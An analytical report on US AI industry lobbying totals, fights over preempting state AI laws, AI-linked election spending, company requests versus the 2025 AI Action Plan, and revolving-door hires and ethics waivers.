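Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a larger figure of almost $130 million for AI-related lobbying in 2025. It adds up what outside lobbying firms earned under filings that matched keywords such as "AI", "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". If a filing covers both AI and taxes, the whole fee counts. But the figure excludes the reports that companies file for themselves, and so the cost of in-house lobbyists. It also excludes advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying.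 The firm Forbes Tate Partners, for example, helps the defence company TurbineOne with its messaging on AI but isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody discloses the fees.

The $130 million is therefore more than clients paid these firms for AI work, but less than the total spent to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Government applied the same rule throughout, so its figures are better evidence of the trend. Fees in the last quarter of 2025 were 38% higher than a year earlier. Not all of the money came from AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against them, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, about as much as Nvidia did.

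### Why the totals disagree

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the investigative newsroom of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million (7.5 / 1.23). But The Next Web's second-quarter figures for the same three companies are $1.2 million, $1.97 million and $1.25 million, which add up to $4.42 million. The reason for the $1.7 million difference is unclear.

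The most likely explanation is that POGO counted outside firms' fees twice. Suppose a company spends $1 million on its own lobbyists and pays a lobbying firm $300,000. House guidance requires the company to include all payments to outside firms in its total, so it must report $1.3 million. The lobbying firm separately reports $300,000 of income from the company. Someone who searches the database for the company's name and adds up every result will get $1.6 million. Dan Auble, a researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, warned of this double counting when answering a question from Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*. He advised excluding the outside firms' reports for clients that also file their own.

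Double counting would explain the direction of the gap, but the size of the gap is a little surprising. To account for it, the three companies would have had to pay outside firms about $1.7 million in one quarter, or some $560,000 each. Bloomberg Government's comparison with the recording industry suggests that Nvidia paid outside firms only about $1 million for AI-related work in all of 2025. Fees may well have risen that fast, given Anthropic's troubles and OpenAI's growth. Late or amended filings could also explain part of the gap. They evidently changed POGO's figures slightly, since POGO first put the quarterly increase at 22%. Only a comparison of the individual reports could show what caused the gap.

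If double counting is the whole explanation and inflated both quarters' totals by the same proportion, the companies' real total for the third quarter was about $5.4 million, and the 23% growth rate is still correct.

The Washington Examiner's figures for Anthropic also look too high. It puts the company's spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million. If that total runs to the end of 2025, subtracting $210,000 for 2023 and Axios' figure of $3.1 million for 2025 leaves about $1.8 million for 2024. But the Examiner also reports that Anthropic's spending rose every quarter through that period, and the company spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, so it can't have spent more than about $1.4 million in 2024.

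The opposite mistake also occurs. A study described in Roll Call's *Common Filing Errors Obscure Lobby Reports* (2010) found that some 1,200 organisations had apparently left outside firms' fees out of their own reports, omitting at least $338 million over 12 years. For a company that makes this mistake, adding the outside firms' reports to its own gives the correct total. An analyst therefore has to check how each company files before choosing a method.

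Lobbying totals also depend on which of a company's legal entities are counted. Bloomberg Government combines two entities to get OpenAI's total and three to get Google's. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios gives $2.9 million for Google, while Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $4.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. The $1.2 million difference is more than OpenAI spent that quarter.

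### The attempts to override state laws

Many states began writing AI laws while Congress passed very little. A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A company that operates nationally would then face one set of AI rules instead of many, or no AI rules if the federal government has none of its own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators negotiated over a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

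President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Such an order can pressure states, but it can't repeal their laws.

In 2026 the argument returned to Congress, where preemption has become the main obstacle to a federal AI law. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described the competing bills as they stood on 9 October. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes preemption, and the Republican chair of the responsible House committee had partly endorsed it. Many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because it included preemption. Two of them, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, were preparing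 a bill for a federal agency that would set standards and an "emergency switch" to shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework called for constant oversight of frontier models and did not include preemption. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a Senate bill but appeared far from agreement. Hashim and Irwin expected none of these proposals to pass in 2026.

AI companies have taken different positions on blocking state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in its proposals for the AI Action Plan. In *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of blanket preemption. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025. Its chief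 executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that June that the moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and asked for a federal transparency rule instead.

Lobbying filings are almost useless for discovering these positions. When cainhillier searched the filings for federal preemption of state AI rules, nearly all the results were irrelevant. The subject only became prominent in AI policy in mid-2025, and most earlier mentions concerned financial institutions.

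### Money for elections

After losing in the Senate, parts of the industry turned to funding elections. They gave mainly to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The lobbying totals above don't include these donations.

Leading the Future is the largest of the new groups that favour light regulation. Its biggest funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another major backer. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Meta set up its own groups and pledged tens of millions of dollars to them, according to Issue One (2025). Issue One also counted at least three new super PACs with money from major technology companies between July and September 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026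 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Industry-wide totals tend to hide this split. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the midterms, and names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. The report treats the money as one effort to elect sympathetic candidates, but some of it was spent to support candidates whom the rest was spent to defeat. An activist whom POGO quotes goes further, claiming that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Anthropic's donation contradicts. The imbalance is still large, since Anthropic's $20 million is less than the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. alone.

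As with lobbying, the total depends on what is counted. Issue One's count of more than $190 million by April 2026 is higher than the Campaign Legal Center's figure from five months later because Issue One covered large technology companies generally. Terpstra (2026), in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, reported what the groups had spent on races, which can lag well behind what donors have given them.

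The new groups didn't exist yet in July 2025, so they couldn't have influenced that vote. But they could have affected what members of Congress did in 2026, when legislators considering an AI bill had to think about who might pay for advertisements in the next campaign.

### Did the companies change the outcome?

The five checks give different answers for Congress and for the White House.

Access was unequal. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that corporations and corporate trade groups made up all of the top 30 employers of AI lobbyists in 2025, and 91 of the top 100. The US Chamber of Commerce led with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Issue One (2026) found that six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) together had 324 lobbyists on all subjects in the second quarter of 2026. But the filings exaggerate the companies'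 advantage on the moratorium, because its opponents included state attorneys general and Republican governors, who can reach their own senators without hiring a lobbyist or filing a report.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stated their positions before the Senate voted, so neither was claiming credit or denying responsibility afterwards. The evidence about the companies on Tech Oversight's list is weaker because it comes from an opponent and dates from 2026.

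Supporters of preemption lost in Congress when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. In the quarter before the vote, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million, a total of $13.5 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Nobody knows how much of that went toward the moratorium, and these companies also lobbied on many other issues, including taxes and trade. Still, the vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest spenders generally get the outcomes they lobby for. In the next quarter, Meta spent $5.8 million again and Google's spending rose to $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

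The companies may have had influence despite the defeat. The House had already passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, a remarkable gain for the industry, and lobbying may have helped to put it there. The Senate was also less united than the final vote suggests, because some senators who had been willing to accept a shorter ban voted to remove the provision once the compromise had failed. Opponents had strong reasons of their own. Governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and several senators worried about children's safety online. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose withdrawal ended the compromise, also wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The music industry has lobbyists too, so its influence may partly explain the AI companies' defeat.

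Trump signed the executive order, which moved policy towards preemption, on 11 December 2025. The day before, he met technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman at the White House. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes them as successfully pressing for ways to secure American dominance in AI, including more chip exports. The meeting can't have been the origin of the policy, because Trump had called for a single federal standard in July and a draft of the order had leaked in November. A researcher with only a meeting log might wrongly conclude that the meeting produced the order.

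Earlier contact could have been a cause, since the companies had told the administration what they wanted in March, months before Trump adopted the position. But the administration had already cancelled its predecessor's AI safety rules and might well have disliked state regulation without any prompting. It also had advisers and donors from venture capital who held the same view. In the earlier formula, the unobserved outcome N might be a similar order signed a few months later, in which case the companies' influence was small. The public evidence doesn't rule out a larger role, but establishing one would take internal White House documents or testimony from officials who changed their minds.

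Anthropic was on the winning side in July and the losing side in December, so its critics can't attribute both results to its lobbying. OpenAI, Meta and Google had the opposite results, and by October 2026, after more than a year of trying, none of them had obtained a federal law overriding state AI laws.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law for frontier developers. It would require them to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and have independent evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a developer with a much stronger model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

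David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

The charge has a reasonable argument behind it. Testing, assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has a million customers or a hundred million, so they burden a newcomer more. A company training its first frontier model would also need the tolerance of a government that had learned from the existing developers what safe practice looks like, much as Dickinson fears. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and Stigler's theory gives an obvious reason to be suspicious when the leading companies in an industry agree that it needs a gatekeeper. Some of that suspicion predates the plan. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney,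 2026), a newspaper column from September, criticised the AI companies' support for regulation, though Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business already has custody of such rules "as the father of the regulations".

Amodei's defenders can point out that the plan would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else. The company with the strongest model reaches each waiting period first, and its rivals can use those months to catch up. The law would mostly not apply to small companies that don't train frontier models. Anthropic also opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules. When Amodei published the plan, the company was delaying its own next training run by at least six weeks. If the danger is real, a company that slows down alone mostly lets a less careful competitor take the lead, so a company that sincerely wanted more caution would have to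 ask for a law that covers everyone.

The waiting period looks like the weakest part of Sacks's argument, because it would hurt the leading company most. The strongest part is the power to block training runs, because officials could use it against a challenger with a short safety record while routinely approving established companies' runs. The text of a law would have to include some protection against this.

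The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, which requires evidence that policy has moved away from the public interest. The government has not yet adopted the plan. Sacks is predicting capture, as Olney did about the railroads in 1892, and like Olney he has a side in the dispute. His prediction will become testable if Congress takes up a bill. The relevant clauses will be those that determine how large a developer must be to come under the law, who pays for the evaluators, what appeal a company has against a blocked training run, and whether the bill replaces stricter state laws with weaker federal rules.

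## Who shaped the US AI Action Plan of 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after several frontier developers sent it written requests. Their filings and the final plan are both public, so anyone can compare them request by request, but the White House never released a draft.

### How the administration made the plan

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office. Two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should be in it, but the administration had already chosen the direction. According to the official notice, NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), the plan was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". (NITRD is the federal office that coordinates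 computing research, and it collected the responses.)

Comments on the plan closed on 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported a total of 8,755 a week later, but that was an early count. NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to*, has 10,068, after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Just Security's list of commenting organisations includes think tanks, a civil liberties group and a trade body for news publishers, as well as AI companies.

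Dean Ball, a senior adviser at OSTP, was the main drafter of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House released on 23 July. The plan carries the names of Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, along with David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It runs to 28 pages and came out with three related executive orders (Lima-Strong, *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan sets nonbinding policy goals, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). A company whose request made it into the plan had therefore won a recommendation that federal agencies might or might not carry out.

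### What the companies asked for

On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) submitted ten pages to the consultation on the plan. A week later, OpenAI (2025) submitted 15 pages and Google submitted its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta (2024) had already urged a federal telecommunications agency in March 2024 to support open models, which anyone can download and modify. That November, its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that open models could help the US win the global race.

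The table compares eight requests with the policy text reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies.

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Already the administration's view? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | No override; less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Partly: it opposed burdensome rules in general |
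| Protect AI training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Unclear |
| Keep the three-tier rule on chip exports | OpenAI (looser), Anthropic (tighter); Google criticised the rule | Nothing on the rule; better enforcement and new controls | No: it announced the rule's repeal in May |
| Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Nothing on the H20 | It restricted sales in April, then relented in July |
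| Speed up permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Exemptions from environmental review; use of federal land | Yes |
| Support open models | Meta; OpenAI in part | A whole section in favour | Unclear |
| Have government test frontier models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Testing in partnership with developers | Unclear in March |
| Set security standards for AI computing sites | Anthropic | New standards for high-security data centres | Unclear |

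OpenAI had proposed that companies that voluntarily let the federal government examine their models be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the incentive to Insurance Journal (2025) as "you don't have to go through the state stuff". The plan includes federal testing but not the legal protection that OpenAI wanted in return. The White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, but added that Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". OpenAI acknowledged in its own filing that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so the most the plan could have done was call for one. The Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan was released.

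OpenAI and Google, two of the best-connected companies in the country, had less success with their copyright requests, which the plan's recommendations don't address. OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones couldn't. Google wanted to preserve fair use and exceptions for text and data mining. The companies faced organised opposition. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments, one from an animation artist and one from the owner of a small business, attacking OpenAI and Google for demanding "special carve outs in copyright law". The administration may have avoided the subject because strong lobbies disagreed, or because the courts were already dealing with it.

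Export controls divided the companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Anthropic wanted parts of the rule tightened. Buyers in second-tier countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would repeal the rule, which suited Google best. But Google's filing was one objection among many to a rule that Trump had inherited from Biden, so it's hard to give Google much credit for the repeal.

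Anthropic also lost on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In April, the administration began requiring licences for H20 sales to China, much as Anthropic had hoped. But in July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences. Other parts of the plan are closer to Anthropic's position, such as the recommendations for new controls on components of chipmaking equipment and closer monitoring of where chips end up.

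OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got much of what they asked for on permits. OpenAI had suggested "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole classes of project from full review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the plan recommends new ones for data centres. Anthropic had suggested building on federal property, and the plan recommends that too. These matches may not reflect the companies' influence, because the administration was already pursuing similar goals. By July it had rewritten environmental review rules at almost every relevant agency, and Anthropic had praised Trump in its filing for making energy supply "a Day 1 priority". The plan doesn't include Anthropic's more specific request, a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027.

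The plan favored open models, as Meta did. The White House wrote that such models have "geostrategic value", which is close to Clegg's argument. But academic research bodies and other private companies also recommended open models in their comments, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). The administration also had a strong reason of its own to want American alternatives, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model free of charge in January 2025.

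### The best case for influence

Government testing of AI models is the part of the plan that companies most plausibly changed. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Its future was uncertain in March 2025, because Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI and his officials disliked talk of AI safety. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute, and OpenAI proposed "reimagining" it as a single point of contact for companies. In June the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan makes CAISI responsible for evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

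Some of the wording also matches. Anthropic asked for national security evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan's recommendation on testing uses the same six words. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan has CAISI look for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors" in adversaries' systems. Anthropic recommended sharing threat intelligence through something like the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers used by other critical industries. The plan creates an AI version, though mainly to protect critical infrastructure rather than AI companies. Copying would have been proper, and OpenAI's filing states that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution".

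But these are stock phrases in national security policy, and other groups were making similar points. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), a separate comment from an industry body whose members include frontier developers, also discussed managing security risks. A fair test would search all 10,068 responses for the same wording, since a phrase used by 50 commenters isn't evidence of any one commenter's influence. Security agencies may also have had their own reasons to keep the institute. The companies probably made its survival more likely, but no one knows by how much.

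Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted on testing either. It had written that developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks, but the plan doesn't require this.

### Did companies flood the government with information?

A well-known theory of capture is that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that less wealthy groups can't match or check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". Tran and colleagues examined whether this happens in public comments on AI policy.

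Tran and colleagues searched federal notices for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", and kept 40 dockets (official files for proposed rules or requests for comments) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be closely related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets contained 13,698 comments in total. Most of these probably came from the Action Plan consultation, since the researchers downloaded comments from NITRD, which published all 10,068 comments on the plan.

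The researchers then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed unreadable files and near-copies from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the sources that each comment cited, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments marked up by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect.

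Longer comments tend to have more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The last column below is that number multiplied by the ratios the researchers report.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations at typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
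| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, which can be anything from technical reports to company blogs.

The Action Plan filings fit other good evidence that AI companies don't overwhelm officials with research in public comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted 37 pages in total, which an official could read in an afternoon, so any advantage they had didn't come from the volume of their filings.

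The study is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory as a whole. Wagner's concern is volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of it. Businesses were also the largest group in the data, with 709 comments. The study counts trade associations separately from the businesses they often represent. These associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so the business figures leave out some of industry's evidence.

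Counting citations is also a poor way to measure what companies know that others don't. Anthropic told the White House that its latest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to assist with parts of biological weapons development, and cited its own report on the model. Hardly anyone outside the company could have supplied that information, but the footnote adds no more to a citation count than a link to a newspaper does.

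Tran and colleagues also looked at self-citation. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of it, and only 10 of them were businesses. A passage in the paper's discussion section says that business commenters cited their own research most often, but this contradicts the paper's figures. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. One of the statistical models also covers 26 dockets rather than 40, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.

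The study can't show whether officials used any of this evidence. Many of the dockets haven't led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. The study also leaves out what companies tell officials in meetings.

### Dean Ball's move to OpenAI

Before joining the White House in April 2025, Ball was a think-tank researcher who wrote critically about state AI laws. He left in August, a few weeks after the plan came out, and became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired him. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, wrote that Ball would start on 6 July as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, and report to chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and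 society.

It looks suspicious when an official writes a plan that AI companies like and one of those companies gives the official a senior job within a year. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence, profiles Ball in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) and describes the plan as "primarily drafted" by him.

If Ball had tilted the plan towards OpenAI in the hope of a job, the plan should suit OpenAI better than it suits rivals, or better than a plan by another drafter in the same administration would have. It doesn't suit OpenAI better than its rivals. OpenAI got nothing on copyright, no legal protection in return for testing, and no three-tier export system. Anthropic also gained from the provisions on permits and testing that helped OpenAI, and the section on open models favours Meta. One advantage the plan gives for open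 models is that startups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", which in 2025 mainly meant companies such as OpenAI.

The second comparison is harder because there is no other draft to look at. But the administration had announced a plan to remove burdens on AI companies before Ball arrived, and Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the final plan. A different drafter would probably have produced a plan with much the same direction, though perhaps with less on testing or open models.

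Officials who expect to work in an industry one day may also go easy on all of it, even without a deal or a particular employer in mind. The plan is friendly to AI developers in general, but this motive is difficult to test in Ball's case because he favoured light regulation before he had any power over it. OpenAI may have hired him because it already agreed with him, or because he understood how the administration worked. In either case, his earlier views could explain both the plan's approach and his hiring.

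Ball's own account of when OpenAI first approached him would help. It would be serious if they had discussed a job in the spring of 2025, or if he had overruled colleagues on a clause that OpenAI cared about, but no evidence of either has emerged. The stronger concern is that in July 2026 OpenAI gained an employee who knew the officials carrying out the plan and how they thought. The same distinction between favours done while drafting a plan and connections useful to a later employer applies to Matt Clifford, who drafted the British plan and later joined Anthropic.

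### The five checks

Anyone could email a comment to OSTP, so formal access was about as equal as it can be. Private access is largely hidden from the public, because the White House appears not to publish its visitor logs and the public record doesn't show who spoke to Ball, Kratsios or Sacks between March and July. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the plan "a billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. That is a judgement about who benefits from the plan, and it could be right even if no company had met anyone at the White House.

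The companies' positions are unusually well documented, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put theirs in writing four months before the plan was released. Their reactions afterwards are much less useful as evidence. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has a collection of statements from companies and trade groups praising the plan, some of which say little about what those groups had asked for. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its filing, which could mean that the White House took them from the filing or only that the two agree.

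Without a draft, movement can only be measured from what the administration had already said and done. By that measure, there was little movement on deregulation or permits. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* concludes that the plan mostly consolidates executive orders that Trump had issued since January. In the earlier formula, N (the result without the companies' efforts) was probably close to the final text on deregulation and permits, but may have been further from it on testing.

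Companies also borrowed language from the administration. OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's January order at the top of its filing, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. Companies have good reason to describe what they want from a government in the government's own terms, so when a filing and the plan sound alike, the company may have been repeating what the administration had already said.

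The companies lost on more than copyright and state laws. Google had asked for a national privacy framework, easier challenges to weak patents and more use of immigration powers to recruit AI experts. OpenAI wanted a National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines and pipelines, and faster security approval for AI tools sold to the government. The plan includes none of these. It also says federal agencies should buy a large language model only if its developer keeps it objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", a condition that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had requested. This condition was part of Trump's own agenda, and it gave the companies a new and rather vague standard to meet before they could sell to the government.

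## US staff movements and advisory seats

Dean Ball is one of more than a hundred people known to have moved from senior US government posts to the AI industry since the start of 2025. It is hard to judge whether that is a lot without knowing how many officials left government for somewhere else in the same period.

### Counting the people who moved

The longest list is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which on 3 August included 98 former senior Biden officials who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Fewer than half therefore worked for those three frontier developers. The watchdog's definition of an AI company also includes chip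 makers, defence firms, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI.

The rate at which Biden officials moved to the AI industry can't be calculated from this list, because the watchdog's staff searched only for former officials who now work there. A rate also requires the number who could have moved, which is unknown. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts. The 98 would be about 2.5% of a pool that size, but almost 20% of a pool of 500 top officials. Even a correct rate would need a comparison, such as the share of officials who joined banks or law firms.

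The list does give a minimum count of moves, and it matches people's old offices with their new employers. It can also help check imprecise claims. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in a post that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended (reproduced in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By August the list showed that OpenAI had hired over 50% more former Biden officials than Anthropic, although it covers officials of every kind and Sacks was referring to AI staff.

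*Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study from the think tank Brookings, looked at what 27 former federal chief AI officers did next. Federal service mostly reinforced the careers they already had and seldom redirected them. Because the researchers chose people by the government job they had held, they can calculate the share who took a given path, though with only 27 people, each one shifts that share by nearly four percentage points.

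Few of these officials set national AI strategy. President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists their duties as coordinating their own agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks. Their joint council coordinates AI governance across agencies, according to Desouza (2026). GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* reports that Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had spent 15 years in federal science and data jobs and is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue. A frontier developer hoping to change export controls would gain little from hiring someone with that background.

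Someone "continuing an existing career" can still be going through a revolving door. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, came from the data company Palantir and left in 2026 to go back there, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley's *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (2026). Government service did not redirect his career, but critics of the revolving door worry about exactly this kind of move from a company into government and back.

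A better group to start from would be everyone who worked on national AI policy. Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology outlet critical of Biden's approach, did something close to this. It checked on 35 former Biden staff members whose work had involved AI policy, plus 10 people from a Defense Department office. Most of the top officials had gone to universities and think tanks, and some had joined the AI industry. The outlet chose whom to include, so its findings are only weak evidence that moving to industry was common for these officials but not the usual path.

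### David Sacks's post and waivers

Sacks's move from industry into government left better records because the White House had to justify his investments in writing. Trump named Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks remained a partner at Craft while serving as a special government employee, a category meant for temporary experts. These employees may work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period and may keep drawing pay from a private employer.

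Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in government matters that would affect their finances. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stand aside from the decision (recusal) or get a waiver. A waiver is lawful if the investment is "not so substantial" that it seems likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for policy on the whole digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks received another for AI.

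The paperwork showed that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks (Weiss, 2025). His remaining stakes in private crypto companies came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR story, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That number is less informative than it sounds, because many software start-ups had "ties to AI" by 2025 and a count of investments doesn't measure their value.

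A percentage can also make a large holding look small. For an official with $500,000 in investments, 3.8% is $19,000, but for one with $1 billion it is $38 million. NPR calls Sacks a billionaire, so even a small share of his wealth could have been worth tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders couldn't check because his financial disclosure form was not public when Warren wrote in May 2025.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars at substantial cost to his wealth. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

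The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive, since an investor who wanted only to profit from the job would have kept more. The second part is weaker. According to Warren, the crypto waiver stated that the White House had consulted the ethics office but that the decision was its own. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. The White House also acknowledged that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his own investments, which is why he needed a waiver.

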